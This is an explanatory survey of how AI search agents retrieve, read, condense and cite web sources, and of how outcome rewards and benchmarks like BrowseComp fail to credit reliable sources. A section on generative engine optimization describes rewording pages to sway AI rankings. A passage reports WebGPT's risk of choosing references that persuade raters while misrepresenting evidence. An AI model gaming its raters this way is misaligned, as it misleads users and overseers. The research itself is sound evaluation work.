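Language models wrote some of the pages that agents find. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited by the four services they studied and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classed about 16% of the 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Those pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's.

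The detector, Pangram, probably missed some AI-generated pages. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI-generated ones, but when Allaham and Diakopoulos then tested it on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated news, it classified 31% as human-written. They therefore treat 16% as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the pages they could read, but the AI-generated share is unknown for the other 27% of cited pages, which included PDFs, videos and dead links.

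The audit has no figure for the pages that the services found but didn't cite, so it doesn't show that search tools or models prefer AI-generated text. AI-generated text can be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites, including the US National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers.

Blocking the worst sites would not remove much of this material. The 25 most-cited sites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. The rest were spread across more than 1,700 other sites, two thirds of which had only one flagged page among the citations. An agent that judged pages only by their domain would miss most of the flagged pages.

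### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization is the practice of changing a page so that AI services return, cite or recommend it more often. Sellers of the technique often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces the figure to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, in a measure that gives earlier passages more weight. The model always received the page, so the experiment provides no evidence that quotations help a search tool find a page.

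Later tests gave weaker results. In C-SEO Bench, which Martinez considers the main corrective to the earlier results, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, and none of the three was in question answering. The gains also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method.

Optimizing a page can even reduce its citations. SAGEO Arena, another test in the survey, covers the whole path from retrieval to citation, using 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence among the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by about 6%. The product at the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose a rewrite lowers the chance that the tool returns a page from 30% to 20%, but raises the chance that an agent that receives the page will cite it from 40% to 50%. The chance of a citation per search then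 falls from 12% to 10%.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, moved the test to real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product for each, with the same specifications and nearly the same price but different descriptions and reviews. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. The version written with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to its rankings, came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. If the wording had no effect, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

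The effect did not hold for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly instead of opening web pages and gave CORE's version an average rank of 5.56 out of 6. Page order also affected the results on ChatGPT, where CORE won for 73.8% of brands with the pages in one order and 93.8% with the order reversed.

Kong and colleagues gave the services the addresses of the pages, so this experiment also did not test whether a search tool would have found them. It does show how easily wording can sway a choice between nearly identical products. Martinez concludes that none of the 45 studies demonstrates a lasting effect, across several services, on whether a page is found. The factors with the most consistent support are a page's relevance to the question and its position among the results, which ordinary search optimization has long tried to improve.

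### Testing for presence

A tester can measure presence without access to the search tool's index, as long as the agent's log includes its result lists.

1. Before running the agent, ask an expert which sources they would consult. For the rice question, the list might contain the national food agency, the health service, a university's food safety pages and a study of *Bacillus cereus*.
2. Run the question several times, in a few different wordings, through the same app or interface that the users will have. Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, based on an audit by Schulte and colleagues. Different wordings matter because even a small edit, such as adding a question mark, can change the sources of an AI Overview.
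3. Go through every result list and mark which of the expert's sources appeared.

If $E$ is the expert's list and $R$ is the set of sources returned in at least one run, the agent's coverage is $|E \cap R| / |E|$. With three of the four rice sources returned at least once, coverage is 0.75. The tester should also note how often each source appeared, because a source returned in only one of eight runs counts toward coverage even though most users would get an answer written without it.

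For each source that is missing or unused, a few further checks narrow down the cause.

| What the tester finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The source never appears, even when a query names it | The publisher blocks the crawler, or the index lacks the page |
| It appears only when a query names it | It ranks too low for the agent's own queries |
| It appears, but the agent never opens it | The snippet was uninformative, or the agent preferred another result |
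| The agent opens it but doesn't cite it | The agent rejected the page, found it unhelpful or used it without credit |

Only the last two rows can show anything about how the model itself treats the source. The site's robots.txt file can help with the first row, but it won't show a firewall block. Recording publishers as well as exact addresses also helps, because the tool may return another of the food agency's pages that answers the question equally well.

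## Reading pages, reflecting and deciding when to stop

When the food agency's page appears in the search results, the agent still has to decide whether to open it, what to keep from it and whether to search further.

### Choosing and opening pages

Search agents open few pages. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents step by step on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the agent, the median run made between 14 and 33 searches but opened only one to three documents. Search-result snippets took up 66–85% of the agents' context, while opened documents took up 2–16%. The snippets were up to 512 tokens long, so an agent could often find a fact without opening a document.

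The search tool in this experiment returned a document number, a relevance score and a snippet, but no web address. The agents had to choose by content unless a snippet included the publisher's name. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents prefer to open pages from reliable sites.

An agent can also fail to open a page. Yu and colleagues checked every step that one agent, MiroThinker-30B, took on four benchmarks. Anti-bot defences blocked 392 of 4,666 steps on BrowseComp and 437 of 6,170 on its Chinese counterpart. If the food agency's site blocks the agent and the recipe blog doesn't, the agent has the blog's full text but only a cut-off snippet from the agency.

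An agent may see only part of a page it opens. The harness in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model open a long page at a chosen line or find an exact phrase within it. This saves space in the model's context, but the model can miss a byline at the top or a list of references at the bottom.

### How much of the text is evidence

Most of what an agent reads doesn't support the answer. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, for which annotators had marked the documents containing evidence. One agent used an ordinary keyword search tool, and the other searched the files directly with commands that find a given string. Text from unmarked documents made up 74.4% of the first agent's final context and 52.0% of the second's.

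Some of this text was useful, since a page without evidence can still rule out a wrong answer or suggest a better query. But the figures fit with Liu and colleagues' finding that between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches in their runs, including any pages opened afterwards, turned up no new evidence.

The extra text may also encourage an agent to stop too soon. Kim and colleagues built a search tool that reports how many documents match a query and shows passages only on request. When they added automatic previews, the agent made fewer calls, its accuracy fell from 74% to 70%, and it read 52.5% of the marked evidence, down from 63.9%. They suggest the previews led it to settle on an answer earlier.

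### Keeping a long search within the context window

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it filled its context window. Harnesses deal with this limit in several ways, which affect provenance differently.

| Method | What the model still sees | What happens to the source |
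|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every result and opened page | It stays, among a lot of irrelevant text |
| Hide old results | Recent results and all its own thoughts | It may drop out of view, but the harness can store the page |
| Start afresh | The original question | It is gone unless the agent finds it again |
| Summarise | A shorter text | It stays only if the summary names it |
| Keep a structured record | Fields such as claim, source and date | It stays if every later step copies the field |
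| Divide the work | Other agents' notes | It stays if those agents pass it on |

Zhang and colleagues tested the second method. Their harness keeps the five most recent sets of tool results and replaces each older one with a placeholder that records only the tool call. It stores the address and text of every page separately, so the agent can reopen a page without searching for it again. Hiding old results raised the accuracy of one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 62.9% to 74.6% on BrowseComp-Plus. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on GAIA from 72.8% to 68.0%, a difference of about five questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that hiding text helps a model that can't ignore noise, but takes useful evidence away from one that can.

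A cruder method is to clear the whole search history when it reaches a set length, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 both do, according to *LongSeeker* (2026). On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark that requires very long searches, combining this method with a check before answering raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%. The same strategies added 14 points on BrowseComp.

Summaries keep more, but *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that they lose exact numbers and exceptions to general rules first. Some agents decide for themselves when to summarise. The agent in *Traverse* (2026) can write a memory and reset its context whenever it judges that the search has stalled. *ACM* (2026) gives its model a similar tool, to be used when the context fills up with "dead ends, duplicates, or detail you no longer need verbatim". The tool's description doesn't mention sources,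 and a model could easily mistake a publisher's name for unneeded detail.

An experiment in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why that matters. On a reading test called MultiRC, the researchers kept only the sentences that a model judged necessary for the current question, about a quarter of the text. Accuracy on that question rose by 11.4 points. For later questions about the same text, however, no method of selecting sentences for the current question did detectably better than deleting sentences at random. When an agent is asking how long rice keeps, "one day" looks sufficient, but the reliability of the source often becomes a question only later, when a second page disagrees.

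A structured record avoids this by reserving a place for the source. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), each piece of evidence goes on a card with the claim, its relation to the question, pointers to its sources, an exact quote and, where relevant, a time.

Dividing the work lets each agent read a few pages closely, but the agent that writes the answer may then see only the others' notes. The system in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a planner, several researcher agents that each write a one-page note, and a writer. Each note has its own reference numbering, so reference 3 in one note is a different page from reference 3 in another, and the writer has to keep them apart. A separate registry lists the addresses the agents have checked. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), the researcher agents return their findings with the evidence, the sources, a status and the remaining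 gaps.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) puts a judge between the researchers and the team's shared memory. The researchers must list the sources for each claim. The judge reads those sources, then admits the claim, asks for better evidence or leaves the claim out. The agent that later answers questions is instructed to use the shared claims "and nothing else", so any weighing of sources has to happen at admission.

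### TRACE, step by step

*TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) describes an agent whose reading and note-taking are unusually easy to follow. The agent searches an archive of 3,386 French documents from 1887, drawn from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers, and returns a ranked list of documents instead of a written answer. For example, a historian might ask how parliament debated a new tax and how one of the newspapers, *L'Intransigeant*, reported the debate.

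1. A planner splits the question into sub-questions and aims each at one part of the archive. Here, one goes to the parliamentary record and one to *L'Intransigeant*.
2. For each sub-question, the system collects a first batch of passages by keyword and by meaning, and also by date if the sub-question contains one.
3. The model gives every passage a verdict. ACCEPT means that the passage provides evidence, and the model adds a reason of up to 120 characters. REJECT means that it is off-topic. HOLD means that it may be relevant but the model can't tell yet.
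4. The model rewrites its memory, which has five slots: prior findings, analysis of the question, evidence gathered, remaining gaps and next steps. The new version replaces the old one. At the next step the model sees this memory and a log of its last eight actions, but not its earlier exchanges.
5. The model searches again, and must review the new passages before it can send another query. Duplicate queries and empty results don't use up its budget of steps, but two identical searches in a row force it to stop.
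6. The model looks again at the held passages in the light of everything it has accepted. It then writes a briefing for the next sub-question, with a summary, confirmed facts, dates and names, remaining gaps and search hints. A replanner can change or add sub-questions in response.
7. The system merges the accepted documents and ranks highest those that the most sub-questions accepted. To break ties, the model reads its own stored reasons, not the documents.

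Bian and colleagues tested TRACE on 1,752 questions. On average, its top ten results contained 85.6% of the documents a question required, compared with 73.4% for a single search by meaning. When they added the system's parts one at a time, splitting the question added 8.9 points, the first batch of passages 5.0, memory and replanning 2.4, and the HOLD verdict 0.5. Memory helped most, adding nearly 14 points, when one name or event linked documents in different parts of the archive.

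Reading caused about as many failures as searching. Of the required documents that TRACE missed, the model found 36.8% but judged them irrelevant, and it never found another 36.5%. It held 9.3% but never accepted them, and the remaining 17.4% ranked below tenth place.

TRACE does consider the source when it plans a search, since it looks for a newspaper's version of events in that newspaper. Its verdicts, however, are about relevance. A passage in which *L'Intransigeant* misreports the debate should get an ACCEPT, because it is evidence of what the paper printed. This design suits historians, who receive the documents and weigh them themselves. An agent that used the same three verdicts and then wrote the answer itself would need another step to judge reliability.

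### How a note loses its source

Return to the rice. Suppose that the agency's page dates from May 2026 and the blog post from 2014. As the search goes on, the agency's statement might shrink like this:

| Stage | What the model has in its context |
|---|---|
| Opened page | National food agency, updated 12 May 2026: "Keep cooked rice in the fridge for no more than one day." |
| First note | The food agency advises one day (May 2026). |
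| Shortened note | Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge. |

If the blog's advice is shortened to "Cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge", the model has two notes that differ only in the number. It can't tell which figure is official or which is newer, because neither note includes a publisher or a date. To recover those details, it would have to reopen the pages, which it can do only if the harness kept their addresses or the agent finds the pages again.

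The loss also fits the definition of interchangeable sources. Let $C(x, s)$ be the note that the agent writes about a text $x$ from a source $s$. If

$$C(x, s) = C(x, s') = m,$$

and the note $m$ is all that remains of the page, then every later step receives the same input whichever source the text came from. The probability of each answer, $P(y \mid q, m)$, is therefore the same too. The model might have excellent judgement about food agencies and blogs, but it has nothing to apply it to.

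The best measurements of this loss come from research on agents' long-term memory, not web search. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either directly from the user or from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party's report. They had seven models write memories from these conversations, each under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. For instance, someone else's report that the user lives in Seattle could become "The user lives in Seattle". The other combination avoided the problem only because it recorded none of the claims from the weaker sources.

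On average, the models recorded 26.0% of the claims from weaker sources and overstated the authority of about two thirds of those they recorded, or 17.8% of the total. In a further experiment, Zhan and colleagues told the models which passage to record, and the models overstated the authority of 55.8% of the claims from weaker sources. Also telling them to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%, and the models recorded almost as many claims as before. A similar instruction might help web agents, though this experiment did not test that.

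Instructions to the model don't help if the surrounding program deletes the information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system in which the program that merged notes rebuilt their labels from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including the number of cases that supported each note. The system's developers now automatically test that every merge preserves this number.

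### Deciding when to stop

Search agents tend to find useful evidence early. In a study by Liu and colleagues, about half of the evidence that agents found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that stopping early didn't change the answers.

Long searches are usually a sign of trouble. Runs that ended in a wrong answer or no answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. In about half to two thirds of the failed runs, depending on the agent, the search never found a document that contained the answer. Stopping such a run sooner saves money but doesn't help the agent find the answer, because it needs a different query.

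In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5-mini decide when it had enough evidence. It searched for an average of five to seven rounds, depending on the search tool. They inspected 175 runs and found that some stopped too early and others searched too long. One run spent all seven of its rounds on half of a two-part climate question. Another found the page it needed, on the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon, in the second round but kept searching for four more rounds. A third retrieved 60 passages over twelve rounds, but only 28 of them were distinct.

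Stopping too soon appears to be common. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *SAAS* found the opposite fault, with the share of unnecessary further searches rising to nearly 50% during training. The two results are compatible, because an agent can repeat searches that add nothing and still answer without the fact it needs.

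An agent that stops early also gives more power to whoever orders the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on a simulated site that could push worse products to the top. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages when there was a better one further down. Web search carries a similar risk. If the recipe blog ranks first and answers the question, an agent that stops there won't find out that the agency disagrees.

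### Errors in complete runs

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs of two agents on 403 questions from four search benchmarks and sort such failures into categories. The counts below are totals across the benchmarks. Because a language model assigned the categories, small differences in the counts mean little.

| Main finding in the run | GPT-5-mini | MiroThinker-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 113 | 198 |
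| Stopped before it had enough evidence | 174 | 18 |
| Sent vague or repetitive queries | 67 | 79 |
| Relied on snippets without opening the page | 38 | 34 |
| Ignored evidence it had already retrieved | 6 | 50 |
| Followed irrelevant pages for several steps | 5 | 26 |

GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too early. MiroThinker kept going but wrote poor queries. It also missed evidence in its own results, a problem that a better search tool would do little to fix.

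A correct answer doesn't prove that the search was sound. On XBench-DS, a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 runs without an error. So at least 22 correct answers came from runs the judge considered faulty, usually because the agent had stopped too soon. The model may have guessed or remembered those answers, or the judge may have been too strict.

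Yu and colleagues also examined 100 long reports from each of two deep research systems. A report could have several errors.

| Error in the report | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13 |
| Ignored a contradiction or leaned too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Added claims that the retrieved pages didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |

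One report on the economic effects of small airports put direct spending linked to Rapid City's airport at $153 million. A search snippet gave $295 million, but the report didn't mention the discrepancy. The figures might come from different years or methods, and a reader would need the date and author of each to find out.

The second row of the table is the only category that concerns sources, and it combines two faults. It covers reliance on pages that the agent found early or that were prominent, but not reliance on unreliable pages. An agent that compared every figure and then always believed the least reliable website could fall outside the category.

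### What reflection checks

Reflection is the step in which an agent reviews its progress and decides what to do next. In most of these designs, the agent checks coverage, meaning whether each part of the question has an answer. TRACE lists the remaining gaps. The final check in *LoHoSearch* tests whether the answer meets every condition in the question, but it receives only the question and the model's latest reasoning, not the pages. If that reasoning contains only "one day", the check can confirm that the rice question has an answer but not that the answer came from the agency.

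*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) gives rules for when an agent should continue, change direction or stop. The rules use four signals: how many new documents the searches are finding, how similar each query is to the last one, how close it is to the original question, and which aspects of the question remain uncovered. None of these signals depends on who published the documents, so a run that keeps finding new blogs would count as productive even if the agent had not yet found an official source.

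Checking for contradictions can lead an agent to consider who published each claim. When its notes give both one day and four days for the same figure, the agent has a reason to compare the publishers. But it can do so only if it has found both figures and its notes still have their sources. The check also misses an unreliable page if nothing else in the context disputes it.

A few systems do keep track of sources. *PANINI-DR* describes an earlier agent, Re-TRAC, whose summaries record where the evidence came from and which sources the agent has verified. *VeriTrace* (2026) also scores the quality of sources and records where they disagree. Its developers warn that the first results can still bias the research and that citations can stop matching the pages they cite, so they advise people to check its reports before using them in medicine, law or finance.

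## Training and scoring agents by their final answers

An agent's training rewards partly determine whether it compares publishers when its notes conflict. Early on, people showed a model how to browse and then rated its answers. Since 2025, many developers have instead let the model practise on questions with known answers and rewarded it for each correct answer. The earlier method came closer to rewarding the model for choosing good sources.

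### WebGPT and its human raters

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, quote a passage or stop browsing. The harness stored each quote as a reference with the page's title and domain. The model then wrote its answer from the question and these references, so its input included the domain of each quoted page.

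Training had three parts:

1. **Imitation.** People answered about 6,000 questions in the same browser, mostly questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model learned to reproduce their commands.
2. **A model of preferences.** People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learned from some 16,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer.
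3. **Selection.** The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less.

People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The references were meant to help raters, since checking a claim against a quoted passage is easier than researching it from scratch. Raters read each answer, rated the trustworthiness of the references it relied on, and marked how well those references supported each claim. A claim counted as supported only if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference. Raters then compared the two answers on several points and finally judged their overall usefulness.

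Raters judged the sources, but only their final verdict (better, worse or equal) was used in training. For most of the project, raters could skip the trustworthiness ratings in 90% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but saw no significant improvement. A source's reliability could still affect the verdict, because raters were told to consider unsupported claims first. But the reward model had to learn the effect of reliability from the verdicts alone, and two raters agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

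The model may also have learned some judgement about sources through imitation. Demonstrators were instructed to use trustworthy references, and the model learned to copy the links they chose.

WebGPT answered truthfully more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect these errors occurred because the questions differed too much from those used in training. They also warn that their method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when the references misrepresent the evidence. Preference training can even teach a model to judge a source's quality by the site's name.

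### Search-R1: practice without demonstrations

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models, mainly with 3 and 7 billion parameters, without human demonstrators or raters. They told the models how to format a search and trained them on questions from two existing datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also used reinforcement learning without examples of reasoning to imitate.

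A search trace in Search-R1 contains four kinds of text, each between its own pair of markers: reasoning, queries, search results and the answer. It grows as follows:

1. The model reasons about what it knows and what is missing.
2. If it needs a fact, it writes a query. The harness pauses the model, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the trace.
3. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers. It has at most four actions.

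If the model does neither, the harness inserts a line telling it to rethink.

In one example, the task was to find the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The model trained with a search tool searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran one more search on the town before answering. A model trained without a search tool guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

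The reward depends only on the final answer:

$$r(x, y) = \text{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the whole trace, $a_{\text{pred}}$ is the model's answer and $a_{\text{gold}}$ is the reference answer. EM stands for exact match, which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. This is an outcome reward, because nothing in the trace before the answer earns or loses points. Training looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

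$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a small penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) for drifting away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

The model didn't write the passages in its trace, so training shouldn't treat them as its own actions. Jin and colleagues set $I(y_t) = 1$ for each token that the model wrote and $I(y_t) = 0$ for each retrieved token. Leaving aside the penalty above, training then maximises this quantity for each attempt:

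$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the attempt. The advantage $\hat{A}$ is positive for attempts that training should make more likely and negative for those it should make less likely. Clipping, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, limits how much one update can change the model.

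For the 7B model, leaving out the retrieved tokens raised the average score on seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431. A model of the same size that retrieved passages once before answering, as in RAG, scored 0.304.

The model still reads the passages even though they don't count in the loss. If a passage names its publisher, the model can learn to use that name in its next query or its answer. The mask therefore doesn't prevent an agent from learning about sources, but the agent will learn this only if doing so raises its reward.

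### The group-relative advantage

Jin and colleagues computed the advantage in two ways. Their default, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. The alternative, group-relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and does without that network. The model attempts the same question $G$ times, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ is compared with the rest of the group:

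$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In GRPO, an attempt that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage, and every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. In Search-R1, the model learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, but GRPO training sometimes collapsed later on.

Suppose the question is how many cases of food poisoning a country recorded in 2024, and the reference answer is 4,120. The model makes four attempts.

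| Attempt | What the answer relied on | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The food agency's official statistics | 4,120 | 1 | +1 |
| B | An unsigned page that copied the figure | 4,120 | 1 | +1 |
| C | The agency's table for the wrong year | 3,870 | 0 | −1 |
| D | The model's memory | 4,000 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this value depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. If the formula divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, the advantages become ±0.87, but A's and B's are still equal.

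Training encourages the agent both to open the official statistics, as in A, and to rely on the unsigned copy, as in B. It also discourages visiting the agency, as in C, although the agent's only mistake there was reading the wrong year. In this group, the attempts that used the official source have an average advantage of 0, and the attempt that used the copy has an advantage of +1. Such accidents should even out over thousands of questions, but the formula doesn't distinguish a reliable source from one that happened to have the right answer.

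If all four attempts had been correct, every advantage would have been zero. Once the agent always gets a question right, it learns nothing more from that question, even if it uses the unsigned copy every time. PPO calculates advantages differently but uses the same reward, so it can't give the agent credit for using the official source either.

### What a single-site corpus can teach

All the passages in Search-R1 came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and in the published traces each has only a title and some text. The source $s$ in the definition of interchangeable sources therefore had a single value throughout training, and the model could not get a higher reward by choosing one publisher over another. If it prefers a food agency to a blog, that preference must come from its earlier training.

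A corpus like this can still teach a model which pages to look in. For example, an article about a singer is a better place to find her birthplace than an article about her perfume. But the model may also learn that retrieved text is usually right, which is reasonable to assume on Wikipedia but risky on the open web. Jin and colleagues tested their agent on the same Wikipedia copy, so their scores can't show whether it trusts less reliable sources too readily.

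However, the quality of the results can affect how much the model relies on them. When Jin and colleagues trained with five passages per search instead of three, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.400. They suggest that the additional passages were often irrelevant and may have discouraged the model from using retrieved text at all. If so, the model would have learned to rely less on search results in general, whether they came from the agency or the blog.

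### Open agents and synthetic questions

Later open agents learned from a wider range of sites. This requires many hard questions, which people write slowly and at high cost, so developers have programs write them. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes the process in detail:

1. The system picks obscure subjects from knowledge graphs based on Wikipedia, so that a model can't easily answer from memory.
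2. An explorer agent searches the web for related facts and links them in a larger graph, keeping a reference to the evidence for each. It favours uncommon facts over often repeated ones.
3. The system selects parts of the graph that have long chains of facts, many branches and evidence spread across several pages.
4. A model turns each part into a question. Further models attempt it without tools and then with them, before a stronger agent records a full search for training.

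The new 27-billion-parameter agent first learns to imitate the recorded searches that pass the checks. It then trains with reinforcement learning, using one reward for the outcome and another for the process.

A graph built from many sites gives the agent a chance to learn that some are better than others. But the reference answers now come from whatever pages the explorer read, which creates a problem that Search-R1 largely avoided. SearchArt checks whether the question and answer are consistent, how good the search was and whether the evidence is relevant. A false statement on an obscure page could pass all these checks, and the agent would then be rewarded for repeating it. The preference for uncommon facts adds to the risk, since fewer other pages are likely to contradict a mistake. A developer could at least use the references stored in the graph to remove questions that depend on unreliable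 sites.

Some developers also give feedback on the search itself. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7B model trained with imitation and GRPO answered 6.8% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. It answered 7.7% correctly when feedback on the whole search replaced GRPO, a difference of about seven questions out of 830.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp is the usual test for these agents. OpenAI released it in April 2025. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), it did so because models with fast browsing had already mastered simpler fact-finding tests. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, each with a short answer. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that people wrote the questions and OpenAI confirmed that its models at the time, including an early version of Deep Research, couldn't solve them.

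Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, ChatGPT's agent led Wizwand's list, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, with 68.9%. The best open agent on the list that was trained for research, MiroThinker-v1.0-72B, scored 47.1%. The 2026 scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the SearchArt paper, and two sites that collect published results, Steel.dev and LLM Reference.

| System | Set-up | Score | Date |
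|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Several agents | 93.3% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Four agents in parallel | 92.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 91.5% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | One agent | 91.2% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | One agent | 90.8% | July 2026 |
| Ornith-1.5-397B | Not recorded | 86.6% | November 2026 |
| AREX-2 (open weights, 27B) | Up to 1,500 turns | 84.0% | September 2026 |
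| SearchArt (27B) | One agent | 70.1% | 2026 |

The leading systems' scores are now so close that small differences mean little. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, leads Claude Opus 5 by about nine questions.

The scores also depend on the harness and the search tool. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% when the harness clears old context completely and 69.0% when it condenses that context in a simpler way. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, tested four models with four search providers. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns.

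### BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp runs on the live web, where pages change and nobody can list everything the agent might have found. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a version with a fixed collection of documents. To build it, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the original questions with their answers and asked it for pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the supporting passages and looking for missing evidence. They approved 830 questions.

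To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues split each question into about seven simpler queries and added pages that Google returned for those queries. In the final collection of 100,195 documents, each question has on average 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 that contain the answer and 76 distracting ones.

Because the collection is fixed, an experimenter can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. With a standard keyword search, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With a tool that searches by meaning, it answered 70.1% correctly and made slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4% with the same change. It reached 93.5% when the model received all the evidence documents directly, so GPT-4.1 had much more trouble finding the evidence than using it.

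A 32B version of Search-R1 answered only 3.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 10.4% with search by meaning. It made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than 20. Training on questions that need only a few searches evidently did not prepare it for these questions.

SearchArt, a newer and slightly smaller model, scored 63.5%. *CORE* (2026) also uses a harder version of the benchmark, in which agents answer the same questions by searching 553 million web documents. That collection was assembled independently of the benchmark, so it probably contains more of the copies and errors that agents find on the real web.

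### What a short answer reveals about sources

A wrong answer can be a sign of a bad source. For example, an agent loses the point if it repeats a false date from a fan site and the reference answer has the true one. A right answer to an obscure question suggests that the agent found the fact on a page or worked it out from several, although it may have remembered or guessed it.

But a right answer doesn't show which page the agent relied on. In the food poisoning example, attempts A and B would both score full marks on BrowseComp. If all the pages in the results gave the same figure, the test for interchangeable sources wouldn't distinguish them on this question either. An agent that always recognises the official source can therefore have the same accuracy as one that ignores publishers.

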